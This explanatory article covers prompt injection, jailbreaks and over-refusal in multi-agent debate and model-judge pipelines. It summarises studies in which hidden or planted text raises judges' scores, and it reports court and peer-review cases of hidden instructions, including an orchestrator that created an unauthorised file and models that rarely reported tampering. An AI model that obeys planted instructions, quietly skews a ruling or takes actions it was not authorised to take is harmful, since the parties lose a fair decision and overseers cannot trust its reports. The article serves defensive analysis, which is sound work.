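# Jailbreaks, prompt injection and guardrails in pipelines where language models argue and judge

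## What are these pipelines, and where can they be attacked or blocked?

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. Since 2023 researchers have built systems in which several such models argue about a question before the system settles on an answer. The questions include whether a news story is true, whether an email is a phishing attempt, how good a translation is and how a court should rule. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies of these systems: 14 from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, although its search ended that July. Most of the studies used general-knowledge or mathematics questions, which are easy to score because the answers are known.

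Outside the laboratory, the documents and arguments would often come from people with a stake in the result, some of whom would have a reason to tamper with them. The models' own safety measures can cause a different failure by stopping a model from making a reasonable argument because the topic sounds dangerous. Where either problem can arise depends on how the parts of the system are connected.

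### Two forms of debate

"Multi-agent debate" has no agreed definition, as Motger and colleagues note, and researchers use the label for quite different designs. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) separates these designs by purpose. In debate for oversight, a judge uses competing arguments to assess answers that it might not be able to produce or check alone. In debate for answer generation, models exchange and revise responses to improve a joint output.

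Oversight corresponds to judge-mediated debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question and a separate model decides. Answer generation corresponds to multi-agent debate in the narrow sense, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a vote or a final model call then produces one result. Of the 151 designs that Motger and colleagues extracted, 52.3% left the decision to the group, 39.1% gave it to a judge, and 4.0% mixed the two, usually by calling in a judge when the group failed to agree. The 39.1% includes designs whose debaters have no fixed sides, so it overstates how common judge-mediated debate is.

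Both forms have the same three stages, which *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for attacks on multi-agent debate, calls propose, debate and decide. A component called the orchestrator hands out the task, passes messages between the models and combines their final answers. In the propose stage, it sends each model its instructions, and each model returns an answer with its reasoning and evidence. In the debate stage, every model reads what the others wrote in the previous round and responds, for as many rounds as the designer allows. In the decide stage, the orchestrator produces the output from the last responses, often through one more call to a language model. In judge-mediated debate, the models give opening statements in the propose stage and rebuttals in the debate stage, and the judge's ruling is the decision.

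Text spreads easily through these stages. Motger and colleagues found that 86.1% of designs pass messages on word for word and 72.2% connect every participant to every other, so a sentence from one model can reach all of them within a round. Text from documents spreads less directly. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, the models share their responses but not the raw search results, so a document's text reaches the other models only if the model that read it repeats it.

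*Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień, 2026) tested a multi-agent debate and a courtroom format on the same 1,250 yes-or-no questions, four-fifths of them legal, with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in every role. In the multi-agent debate, three models answered, revised twice and voted, which took nine model calls. In the courtroom format, a plaintiff argued for "yes", a defendant argued for "no", the plaintiff replied and a judge decided, which took four. The average scores of all the methods, including a single model call, were within 1.5 points of one another. But the debate designs answered roughly 7.5% to 10% of the questions differently from the single model, and about half of those answers were right. The choice of design could therefore change who wins an individual case, even though it barely changes the average score.

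### Two designs in more detail

*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DebateCV, a fact-checking system modelled on newsroom sessions in which fact-checkers critique each other's assessments. One debater supports a claim and another attacks it, both using the same evidence. After each round a third model, the Moderator, summarises the arguments, identifies the points in dispute and ends the debate if nothing has changed. It then rules, with reasons, that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting or is insufficient. To motivate the design, He and colleagues describe a single-model system that rejected the claim that 52% of Nigerians live in urban areas. The system relied on a 2008 figure of 36%, although it had also retrieved a newer source for the 52%. A debater assigned to defend the claim would have reason to cite that source. In early trials the debaters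 argued well, but the Moderator struggled with complex claims that needed a long debate.

*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SimCourt, which follows the procedure of a Chinese criminal trial and is mainly for legal training. Its inputs are the defendant's details, the indictment and the evidence. Models play the judge, prosecutor, defence attorney, defendant and stenographer through five stages: preparation, investigation, evidence, debate and a final statement. The judge then issues a sentence with reasons. The participants use search tools to look up statutes and similar cases, and at the end of each stage they summarise it for later use. Zhang and colleagues compared the sentences with those in 200 real cases. The simulated judge's prison term fell within the same statutory range as the real one in 88.0% of cases, against 87.0%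 when they removed the simulated trial. The trial made a large difference to decisions on probation, which were correct in 73.0% of cases with it and 50.5% without it.

In both designs, the component that makes the decision also directs the process, so an attacker who controls that component can control the process as well as the decision. Both designs also rely on outside material, and a DebateCV-style system in public use would have to draw on web pages that anyone can publish.

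### What a model judge does

A model judge is a language model that scores, compares or rules on texts or arguments. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) describe judging as a function, R = P(X, C), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*. The model P takes the texts X and a context C, and returns a result R. The context includes the instructions, the criteria, any worked examples and the earlier exchange. A point-wise judge assesses one text, for example by grading an essay out of ten. A pair-wise judge picks the better of two texts, and a list-wise judge ranks three or more.

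The judging format changes what an attacker must do. With a point-wise judge, the attacker tries to push a score past a threshold. With a pair-wise judge, the attacker can either make their own text look better or make the rival text look worse. In a long ranking, a small gain may move a text past several competitors or none. Designers of debates also have to choose between asking the judge which advocate argued better and asking whether the claim is true, since the answers can differ.

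### A running example

Suppose a city council wants to know whether a supervised drug-consumption site, where people use drugs they bring while trained staff watch for overdoses, raised crime in the surrounding streets. Advocate A argues that it did, and Advocate B argues that it did not. The residents' association and the site's operator submit documents: police incident counts, a survey of shopkeepers, an academic evaluation and press reports. The orchestrator sends the question and documents to both advocates, passes their arguments between them for two rounds, then sends the record to a model judge. The judge rules that the site raised crime, that it did not, or that the evidence is inconclusive. The orchestrator files the ruling and emails it to the parties. In a multi-agent debate on the same question, five models would each answer, read the other four answers and revise its own, and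 the orchestrator would combine the final answers.

| Entry point | Who could reach it | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Whoever words or files the case | The task that every participant receives |
| The documents | Either party, or anyone whose web page a search tool retrieves | What the advocates cite and what the judge reads |
| An advocate | Whoever configures that model, including a party that brings its own | One side's arguments in every round |
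| The orchestrator | An insider, or an intruder on the platform | Who sees what, and which actions follow the ruling |
| The judge | An insider with access to its instructions; indirectly, anyone whose text it reads | The ruling itself |

Liu and colleagues group similar points into three layers, which are orchestration (the question, the orchestrator's instructions and the rule for combining answers), agents (the models' own instructions and roles) and resources (documents, files, emails, web pages and tool descriptions). They don't list a judge separately because their orchestrator makes the final decision.

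The access an attack requires matters as much as its effect. Submitting a document is ordinary use of the system, whereas someone who can rewrite the orchestrator's instructions already controls most of it. An attack through a submitted document that succeeds at a modest rate may therefore be more serious than one that always succeeds but requires control of the orchestrator.

### Jailbreak, prompt injection and open persuasion

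A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce output its guardrails are meant to prevent. In the example, someone words the question so that Advocate A, while describing the local drug trade, writes a usable guide to making the drugs, though the ruling on crime may still be correct.

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material the model should only read or assess. Here, a party submits a shopkeeper survey containing a line that tells any model reading it which side to favour. The survey's figures may all be accurate. NCSC, the United Kingdom's cyber security agency, says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) that the technique works because a language model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives the example of a recruitment screening model that takes hidden text in a CV as a command to approve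 the candidate.

Open persuasion works without giving the judge any instructions. Advocate A points out that police recorded far more incidents after the site opened, but leaves out that the city doubled its patrols in the same months. If the judge goes wrong, it is because it accepted a bad argument. A forged police table also counts as open persuasion if it contains only false figures and no instructions. Experiments often combine the methods. In one test, Liu and colleagues planted fabricated documents that both misstated a fact and told the model to pass the false version on.

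Authors use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" differently. Learn Prompting's 2024 explainer *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* defines injection as overriding the developer's instructions and jailbreaking as bypassing safety mechanisms, and warns that people often conflate them. Liu and colleagues classify their jailbreak tests as "direct prompt injection", so figures with the same label may refer to different attacks.

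### Guardrails and over-refusal

A guardrail is meant to stop harmful output. It can be a trained refusal, a written rule in the prompt, or a filter. The developer builds trained refusal into the model, and the council in the example could not simply switch it off. Whoever sets up the pipeline writes the rules in the prompt, and might tell both advocates never to demean people who use drugs. A filter is a separate program, sometimes another language model, that checks a model's input or output and blocks what it classes as harmful.

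Any of these guardrails can cause over-refusal, which means refusing a legitimate request, or hedging or diluting the answer, because the request resembles a harmful one. Advocate A might decline to link the site with crime because the claim sounds like an attack on a vulnerable group. A filter might discard the academic evaluation because it describes how people inject heroin, which would hurt Advocate B. An outright refusal shows up in the record, but hedging is harder to notice. If Advocate A files two mild paragraphs when it could have made a strong case, and then loses, the ruling looks fair because its side appeared weak.

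### Four bad outcomes and one measure

Four things can go wrong in the example. The judge can reach the wrong verdict, a model can write harmful text, or an advocate can fail to make a legitimate argument. The system can also take an unauthorised action, such as opening a confidential police file or emailing it to a party. Any of these failures can occur without the others. In one run that Liu and colleagues describe, the system resisted the attack and returned the correct answer, but the orchestrator created a file that the task had not authorised.

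For wrong verdicts the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of cases decided correctly without the attack that go wrong under it:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{cases right without the attack and wrong with it}}{\text{cases right without the attack}}$$

Suppose the council tests its pipeline on 20 questions with known answers. Without an attack, the judge gets 12 right and 8 wrong. With a planted document in the file, 3 of the 12 turn wrong and the 8 stay wrong. The attack success rate is the share of correct rulings that the attack turns wrong, which here is 3 out of 12, or 25%. Counting every wrong ruling under attack would give 11 out of 20, or 55%, but the judge makes 8 of those errors without the attack. Dividing the 3 by all 20 cases would give 15%, which makes weak judges look more resistant than they are. A judge that got only 4 right without an attack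 and lost 3 of them would also come out at 15%, although the attack overturned three-quarters of its correct rulings.

Many cases can be excluded. Liu and colleagues tested an older model, GPT-4o, on 100 questions, with three of five participants colluding on a wrong answer. They measured an attack success rate of 28.30%. Among fractions with a denominator of 100 or less, only 15/53 rounds to that figure, so the system had apparently answered just 53 of the 100 questions correctly without the attack.

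For jailbreaks, the rate is the share of attempts that draw out the harmful text, since there is no correct verdict to overturn. Liu and colleagues also compare designs using an amplification factor, which is an attack's effect on a multi-agent debate divided by its effect on a single model.

None of these figures counts arguments that were never made. If over-refusal prevents Advocate A from making an argument and the judge rules wrongly as a result, the attack success rate excludes the case because the ruling was already wrong before any attack.

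## How do planted instructions change a model judge's verdict?

A language model receives all its input as a single sequence of text. Before the council's judge rules, the orchestrator joins the council's instructions, the question, the three permitted rulings, the documents and the advocates' arguments into one sequence. The model produces its ruling by continuing that sequence. Headings and quotation marks can show where the evidence begins, but they are also text and do not stop a sentence in the evidence from acting as an instruction. Developers train models to follow instructions, so a sentence phrased as one can take effect wherever it appears.

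Suppose the site's operator planted a line in the shopkeeper survey. The judge may read the line in the file itself or in the argument of an advocate that copied the passage. The line conflicts with the council's instruction to weigh the evidence. If the judge follows the line, it will rule that the site did not raise crime, whatever the survey shows and however well the advocates argued. Its written reasons may still cite police figures and look like those in any other ruling.

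The operator can do this without breaking into anything, by putting the instruction in a file they are entitled to submit. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this a content-author attack in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. The attacker cannot edit the judge's prompt, intercept messages or read a competitor's submission. Encryption and digital signatures don't help, because the survey did come from the operator and nobody altered it on the way. In the paper's tests, marking off the submitted text with delimiters did not lower the attack's average success rate either.

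### A test with an undisputed answer

In a real dispute, it is hard to know whether a planted line changed the ruling or the case was close anyway. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Too Easily Fooled?* by using sums such as 1 + 2. They put one or two questions in a PDF and added a line naming the answer the model should give. The line was in either black text or white text, and a human reader would miss the white text on the white page.

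OpenAI's GPT-4o answered the single multiple-choice question correctly without the planted line. With the line added, the model gave whichever wrong answer the line named, for all five wrong answers tested and in both colours. Two of the five were letters that did not appear among the options, so the line seems to have replaced the task altogether rather than slightly influenced a close decision.

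Three reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did better on the single-question files. OpenAI's o3 never gave the planted wrong answer, whether the line was white or black. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 never gave it when the line was white, but when it was black, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it on the true-or-false question and DeepSeek-R1 gave it on both types of question. The test was tiny, and the models were answering questions themselves, not grading someone else's answers.

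The colour of the text mattered for some models. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, usually gave the planted wrong answer to the single multiple-choice question when the planted line was black but never when it was white, possibly because white text does not always reach the model. When Guo and colleagues supplied two of the files as screenshots, no model could detect the white line. The danger from hidden text therefore depends partly on whether the orchestrator sends the model a file's underlying text or an image of the page.

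### How far planted text moves a score

Grading is closer to a judge's work. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) at the Wharton School ran about 40,000 grading trials on 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers. The models awarded up to two points on each of five criteria, for a total out of ten. The researchers worded the scale so that ordinary papers would score near the middle, leaving room for scores to rise.

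Each model graded every paper without planted text and then in six altered versions. The planted text was either one sentence or a long paragraph demanding full marks, and it appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. The researchers ran each combination ten times.

Planted text raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of ten, across three model families that were at the frontier when the study ran. It raised scores from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, by an average of nearly 20 percentage points.

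| Model | Effect of planted text on the score | How often the model mentioned the planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero in almost all conditions | 0.1% of trials |
| GPT-5.2, with and without reasoning | Small in some conditions, with no practical importance | Roughly 2.6–2.8% without reasoning |
| Gemini 3 Pro | More than 10 percentage points on the longer papers with text at the beginning or in the middle; none with text at the end | Roughly 2.6–2.8% |
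| GPT-4o mini | Nearly 20 percentage points on average, and most with the long paragraph at the end | Never |

A small test could easily have missed Gemini 3 Pro's weakness, because the planted text had little or no effect in short student papers or when it appeared only at the end. The long planted paragraph had more than twice the effect of the single sentence on the frontier models, though both effects were small, and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini.

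The frontier models mostly resisted the planted text but mentioned it in only 1.4% of trials. This may be partly because the long paragraph included an instruction not to mention it. Models mentioned the paragraph in 0.6% of trials and the single sentence in 2.3%. Both rates are too low for the council to rely on its judge to report tampering. The judge could rule correctly on a file without reporting the planted line in it, and the party responsible could try again in the next case.

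*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly small average effect from a general instruction in peer review. GPT-5-mini reviewed 1,441 manuscripts from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, with and without text hidden from human readers. A general demand for a positive review, of a kind that authors had already hidden in real manuscripts, raised the average rating from 6.86 to 7.21 out of ten. The strengths and weaknesses the model listed hardly changed.

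The placement of the planted text made a modest difference. When it was on the first page, 62.7% of manuscripts received an 8, compared with 59.2% when it was in the middle. Repeating the text made almost no difference, as the average rating stayed between 7.25 and 7.29 whether it appeared three times or nine.

Instructions aimed at one part of the review form had a much larger effect than the general demand, which raised scores by 0.35 points on average. GPT-5-mini never awarded a 10 in ordinary reviews or under the general demand, but it did so in 30% of cases when the planted text asked for that score. An instruction to report only one weakness also worked in 30% of cases. The older GPT-4o-mini gave a 10 to nearly 57% of manuscripts and listed only one weakness for up to 81%.

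### From a higher score to a different decision

A higher score matters only if it changes the decision. Zhu and colleagues found that, even without planted text, GPT-5-mini rated 479 of 500 manuscripts rejected by ICLR at 5 or higher. They had derived that threshold from the human ratings of papers accepted as posters, ICLR's lowest tier of acceptance. A conference that accepted everything the model rated 5 or higher would accept nearly every weak paper anyway, so an attacker would gain little. With a threshold of 8, raising a rating by one step could change many decisions, because the next rating above 6 on ICLR's scale is 8.

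Li and colleagues tested 15 attacks on both scoring and comparing, across eight tasks: translation, summarising news, three kinds of programming work, logic, mathematics and specialist knowledge. Each item had a good reference answer and a deliberately poor one. In the scoring test, the judge saw only the poor answer and should have given it a low mark. In the comparing test, it saw both answers, once in each order, and should have chosen the reference. Eight attacks made fixed changes to the poor answer, and the other seven used an automated search for text that would work.

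The strongest attack combined several of the simpler ones. On translation it succeeded in 94.55% of scoring cases and 51.06% of comparisons. These figures make scoring look far easier to attack, but the two rates count different things. For scoring, Li and colleagues allowed for the possibility that an attack changes the quality of the answer as well as the judge's opinion of it. They calculated an adjusted rise for each case:

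$$\text{adjusted rise} = \frac{\text{score with attack} - \text{score without}}{10} - (\text{quality with attack} - \text{quality without})$$

The judge's score is out of ten, and the quality measure runs from 0 to 1. For translations, a program calculates the quality measure by comparing the answer with the reference. An attack counts as successful if the adjusted rise is above zero. If the judge's score goes from 3 to 5 and measured quality rises from 0.40 to 0.45, the adjusted rise is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, and the attack succeeds. An attack also succeeds if the score stays at 3 and the planted text lowers measured quality from 0.40 to 0.35, because the adjusted rise is then 0 + 0.05 = 0.05. The 94.55% success rate may therefore include cases where the judge's score never changed, and many where it changed too little to affect a decision.

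The comparison rate is easier to interpret because the judge either chose the better answer or didn't. Unlike the attack success rate defined earlier for wrong verdicts, it includes mistakes the judge would have made without an attack. But a judge choosing at random would fail half the time, so at a failure rate of 51.06% the comparison was no longer useful.

Adding competitors made the attacked answer less likely to win. Li and colleagues tested this on two summarising tasks with a small open model, OpenChat-3.5, using two to ten candidates. The attacked answer's share of first places fell most sharply when a third candidate was added, and generally stayed lower after that.

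Subject matter also made a large difference. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the failure rate in comparisons was 74.0% for summaries of computer code and 69.6% for news summaries, but 28.3% to 30.9% for logic, mathematics and specialist knowledge. Li and colleagues attribute this to the criteria, since the quality of a summary is partly a matter of taste, while a solution to an equation is right or wrong.

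The council's question has a factual answer, but the judge cannot check it as it would a sum and must weigh sources of uneven quality, so the higher rates may be the better guide. The judge also chooses among fixed rulings, which is closer to comparing than to scoring. If it instead scored each advocate out of ten and the higher score won, even a small rise in one score could decide a close case.

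### The judge's prompt and the choice of model

Two councils using the same model could face very different risks if their instructions differ. Li and colleagues compared three widely used prompt templates for judges on the translation task. Under one attack, Mistral-7B, a small open model, failed in 37.50% of comparisons with the plainest template and 96.25% with a more detailed one called Arena-Hard. The effect of a template also depended on the model. Under the same attack, Llama-3.1-8B failed in 6.67% of comparisons with the plainest template, in none with Arena-Hard and in 73.33% with a template from Google.

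The strongest attack was also much less effective in this part of the study. Averaging the published results for the four judges gives a failure rate of about 20% to 27%, depending on the template, compared with 51.06% in the main translation test. Such wide variation for one attack on one task is a reason to treat any single success rate as a property of the whole set-up.

The researchers then built their own template by changing one component of the prompt at a time and keeping what worked. This template reduced Mistral-7B's failure rate under the attack just mentioned from 96.25% to 14.17%, but it was not the best choice for every model. OpenChat-3.5, the model they had used to develop it, failed in 6.11% of comparisons on average with the new template and in 2.08% with the Arena-Hard template.

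Ordinary instructions can move scores more than an attack does. When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to review the ICLR manuscripts as an exceptionally critical reviewer, the share receiving an 8 fell from 50% to 7%, though no one had tampered with anything. A council that measured the effect of planted text would have to measure it again after rewriting its instructions.

Newer and larger models are often safer, but the evidence is mixed. In both the Wharton and peer-review results, GPT-4o mini did much worse than later models. Maloyan's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, provides more detailed evidence on size. He tested five judges on 200 cases each, 50 from each of four tasks. An attack succeeded if the judge's score changed by at least two points or its choice between two answers changed. Some attacks gave the judge a direct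 command, while others relied more on altering the surrounding material. The strongest used an automated search, with up to 1,000 queries to the judge per attack.

| Judge | Success of a direct command | Success of the automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.5% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 42.9% |

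Each figure has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points. Google's two Gemma models were about equally vulnerable to the search, even though one has nearly seven times as many parameters as the other. Meta's Llama model, the smallest of the five, resisted the search better than either Gemma model. Maloyan concludes that a model's family and safety training matter as well as its size. The two commercial models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, did best but still failed in more than 40% of cases under the search. Both are now several generations old, so their results are weak evidence about the commercial models that a council would buy today.

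Li and colleagues' results fit less well with the idea that newer models are safer. They ran seven attacks against ten judges in the scoring test. GPT-5 had an average attack success rate of 82.82%, compared with 71.26% for the older GPT-4o. JudgeLM-13B, an open model trained specifically to judge, had the lowest average, 62.26%. But judging models as a group averaged 75.50%, almost the same as the 75.63% for general-purpose open models. Gpt-oss-120B, a large open reasoning model from OpenAI, averaged 92.10%.

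Much of the apparent conflict comes from counting any adjusted rise in score as a successful attack. GPT-5's average adjusted rise was 0.1184, or about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale, and some of that may reflect lower measured quality. An attack can therefore have a high success rate while moving a model's scores only a little, which is closer to what Wanjura and colleagues saw with GPT-5.2.

Newer models did not always shift less, though. GPT-4o had the smallest average rise of the ten judges, smaller than GPT-5's. One simple attack produced an average adjusted rise of 0.86 in gpt-oss-120B, nearly the full length of the scale. The evidence in favor of newer models comes mainly from tests of simple planted text in grading and reviewing, so a council would have to test the particular model and prompt it meant to use.

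### What the attacker knows and can try

Most of the attackers in these studies can only submit a text. They differ in what they know about the judge and in how many attempts they can make before their final submission.

Wanjura and colleagues tested an attacker who knows almost nothing about the target. Their planted text was simple and not tuned to any model, and they warn that more sophisticated attacks could have larger effects. The attacker in the peer-review study knew slightly more: which fields the reviewer had to fill in. That was enough to get perfect scores. This kind of knowledge is easy to get. When a council publishes its procedure, as fairness would normally require, every party learns which rulings the judge can give.

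An attacker who can question the judge repeatedly has a further advantage. Against GPT-4, Maloyan's automated search succeeded 13.3 percentage points more often than the direct command. The council could prevent this by refusing to issue hundreds of trial rulings, but a party might practise on another model. Attacks that Maloyan tuned on one open model succeeded against a different open model in 50.5% to 62.6% of attempts. Keeping the judge's identity secret would therefore offer limited protection if the judge were an open model. Those figures do not cover transfer to commercial models, where Maloyan notes that such attacks may fail.

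Li and colleagues found less benefit from automated searching. Their strongest attack used fixed text and needed no feedback from the judge, yet it beat all seven search-based attacks on all four judges in the main test. Attacks that drew on the internal workings of one model transferred poorly to others, and their average adjusted rise was negative on every judge. The researchers limited the computing effort for each search, so an attacker who searched for longer might do better. They conclude that an attack's fit with the judge's task and output format matters more than its technical complexity, which agrees with the peer-review result.

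Work on tuned attacks goes back at least to 2024. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, Shi and colleagues published an attack that year that makes a judge select the attacker's response, and Raina and colleagues studied attacks on models that assess text.

Li and colleagues tested attacks on PAI-Judge, a commercial judging service from Alibaba Cloud whose workings they could not see. They submitted a flawed answer to two versions of the service. Their standard attacks barely changed the scores, and adapting the attack to the scores that the service returned did not reliably raise them. When they also padded the adapted answer with irrelevant text, the overall score from the basic version ranged from about 4 to about 8 out of ten, depending on the amount of padding, although the errors in the answer stayed the same.

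The attack was unreliable, however. In the more advanced version, some amounts of padding lowered the overall score to about 1, so a party with only one chance to submit could have damaged its own case. The test used a single answer, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

In nearly all of this work, the attacker submits a prepared text and waits for the result. Li and colleagues did not test attackers who know which defences are in place, or attackers who read intermediate replies and adjust what they write next. A debate normally lets a party read replies and adjust. If the site's operator supplied Advocate B, the operator could read Advocate A's argument after the first round and change the planted text before the judge ruled.

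## Has this happened in real courts, arbitration or peer review?

Litigants, lawyers and researchers have hidden instructions in documents that they thought a language model might read. Courts in the United States and Brazil punished several of them in 2026. No court appears to have found that hidden text changed a ruling, and in the best-known case it could not have.

### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

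In October 2025 Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in a Connecticut state court, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. The court denied his motion for default, which asked it to hold that the other side had failed to take a required step. He filed a new version on 24 July 2026.

According to the law firm Harris Beach Murtha's alert *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), Judge Walter Spader was reading the file on paper when he noticed odd white space in two of Elliott's filings. In those places, the electronic versions contained tiny white text instructing any AI model reading the document to agree with it and to treat the earlier denial as an error that needed correcting.

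On 31 July the court ordered Elliott to explain himself at a hearing on 4 August and warned him about concealing text. He hid text again after the warning, and once more on the morning of the hearing. These later messages were jokes and a link to a cartoon clip, with no instructions to a model. At the hearing he said he had been auditing the court to find out whether an AI system was reading his filings, and that the rest was a joke.

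Spader issued his decision on 6 August. Berman (2026) quotes much of it in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*. The judge compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, a private approach to the court by one side, which is improper because the other side cannot answer an argument it does not know about. He also compared it to sending an automated agent to speak secretly to a juror, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*.

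Connecticut had recently adopted a rule requiring people to check what an AI tool produces for court filings, but Spader found that it did not cover someone who tampers with what the tool reads. He relied instead on the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings.

The sanction was narrow. Elliott can no longer file electronically and must bring paper copies to the clerk's office, but his case continues. He objected, in comments to 404 Media, that light-grey text could survive on paper and reappear when the clerk scanned it. That is possible, but white text would disappear in printing because a printer puts down no ink for it.

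Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, so there was no model to follow the instruction. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* adds that Spader denied the motion after reading a printed copy. He did use AI for other work on the decision, having Google's Gemini translate a Brazilian ruling and a feature of the legal research service Westlaw check his authorities. He punished Elliott for trying, writing that "the wrong lies in the attempt."

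The hidden text could also have misled the defence. Harris Beach Murtha point out that lawyers now routinely put an opponent's documents through a model, and the hidden text could have skewed the model's summary.

404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT, which ruled against it. When the reporters asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed one and ignored it. A single test is weak evidence, and a model's later account of its reasoning may not be accurate. 404 Media mentions no warning from ChatGPT before the reporters asked, which would fit the Wharton grading study, where frontier models rarely mentioned planted text.

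Elliott defended the audit by arguing that either the court had no AI system and nobody would ever find the text, or it had one and the text would reveal it. He left out the possibility that a model would follow the instruction and help him win the motion. Someone who only wanted to detect an AI reader could have asked it for a harmless mark, such as an unusual word in its output.

### The Parauapebas case

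Spader found no American decision on the same conduct, so he looked to a Brazilian one from three months earlier. A machine and tractor operator had sued his former employer, a farm, for overtime and other payments in the Third Labour Court of Parauapebas, in the northern state of Pará. His lawyers' first filing contained white text on a white background, addressed to any AI that read it. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* dates the ruling to 12 May 2026.

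The judge fined the two lawyers R$84,250.08 (about US$16,000), which was 10% of the R$842,500.87 claim and half the legal maximum. TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem* reports that the court still awarded the worker part of what he had claimed. The judge held that the client had played no part in the attempt and punished only the lawyers. The state bar then suspended them for 30 days.

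The labour courts use a generative AI system called Galileu to help judges and their staff analyse filings and draft decisions. Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial* reports that, according to the court, Galileu raised an alert and blocked the suspicious passage. The court then changed the font colour to reveal the text, and the judge decided on the sanction after a human check. Folhapress' *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026) reports that the judge found no concrete harm to the proceedings.

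The Brazilian attempt failed for a different reason from Elliott's. Jones Walker, another law firm, observes that no model was reading the filings in Elliott's Connecticut case, while the Brazilian system, Galileu, stopped the text before a model processed it. The evidence that Galileu did this comes from the court that runs it. That evidence shows that Galileu caught this passage, but not how many others it has missed or how often it blocks harmless text.

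Many reports described the case as an attempt to rig the judge's decision, which the lawyers denied. In O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*, they say they aimed the text at the written defence, which the other side's lawyers would draft, and wanted to protect their client from AI. The wording gives some support to their account of the target. The instructions were to contest the claim only superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, and contesting a claim is the defendant's job. The judge thought the text could have weakened either the defence or a draft ruling.

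Even on the lawyers' own account, they tried to sabotage the other side's argument. The equivalent in the council example would be an attack on an advocate. Suppose the site's operator plants a line in the shopkeeper survey telling any model to accept the figures without question. Advocate A follows it and never disputes the survey. The judge then reads a debate in which one side's main evidence appears uncontested. It could rule for the operator without following any planted instruction, and a check on the judge's behaviour would find nothing wrong.

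### Other cases in Brazil

Several more Brazilian cases followed within months. In Paraíba, a judge fined a lawyer a total of R$32,800, and PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reports that an appeal judge refused an urgent request to suspend the penalty. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) describes a case in Bahia in which Galileu again detected the injected text. An AI system wrote the OECD's summary of that case.

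Brazil's Supreme Court dealt with its first prompt injection case in September. A tool built by the court's own technology staff detected the attempt, according to Agência Brasil's *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026). The lawyer admitted the attempt and said he had acted out of "anguish", according to Macia's *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (2026). Justice Cristiano Zanin, who voted to fine him, denied using AI to prepare his votes. On 1 October, Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer R$5,000 in a case arising from the riots of 8 January 2023, according to Maia's *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (2026).

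The largest count comes from the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for most questions of federal law that do not involve the constitution. It opened an inquiry on 20 May 2026, after a group of lawyers told four of its judges that week about 11 criminal cases with signs of hidden instructions, according to GZH's *STJ abre investigação sobre manipulação de inteligência artificial em processos* (2026). By November the court had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings, according to Bonin's *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (2026).

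The STJ had already decided the 11 cases when the lawyers came forward, but that doesn't mean the hidden text affected the outcomes. The court's president said that its drafting system, STJ Logos, includes specific commands that stop such tricks from working. GZH reports no test results to support this, and delimiters and other instructions in a prompt have had mixed results in experiments.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

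Researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their papers before any of the court cases came to light. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding instructions to comment favourably in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Japan, South Korea, China, Singapore and the United States, and most of the papers were in computer science. The instructions were one to three sentences long, usually in white or very small type.

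A co-author at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the practice inappropriate and said the team would withdraw its paper. A professor at Waseda University in Tokyo defended it as a check on "lazy reviewers" who hand their work to a model when the conference forbids it. His argument resembles Elliott's and has the same weakness, because an instruction to praise the paper exposes the reviewer but also helps the author if nobody notices it.

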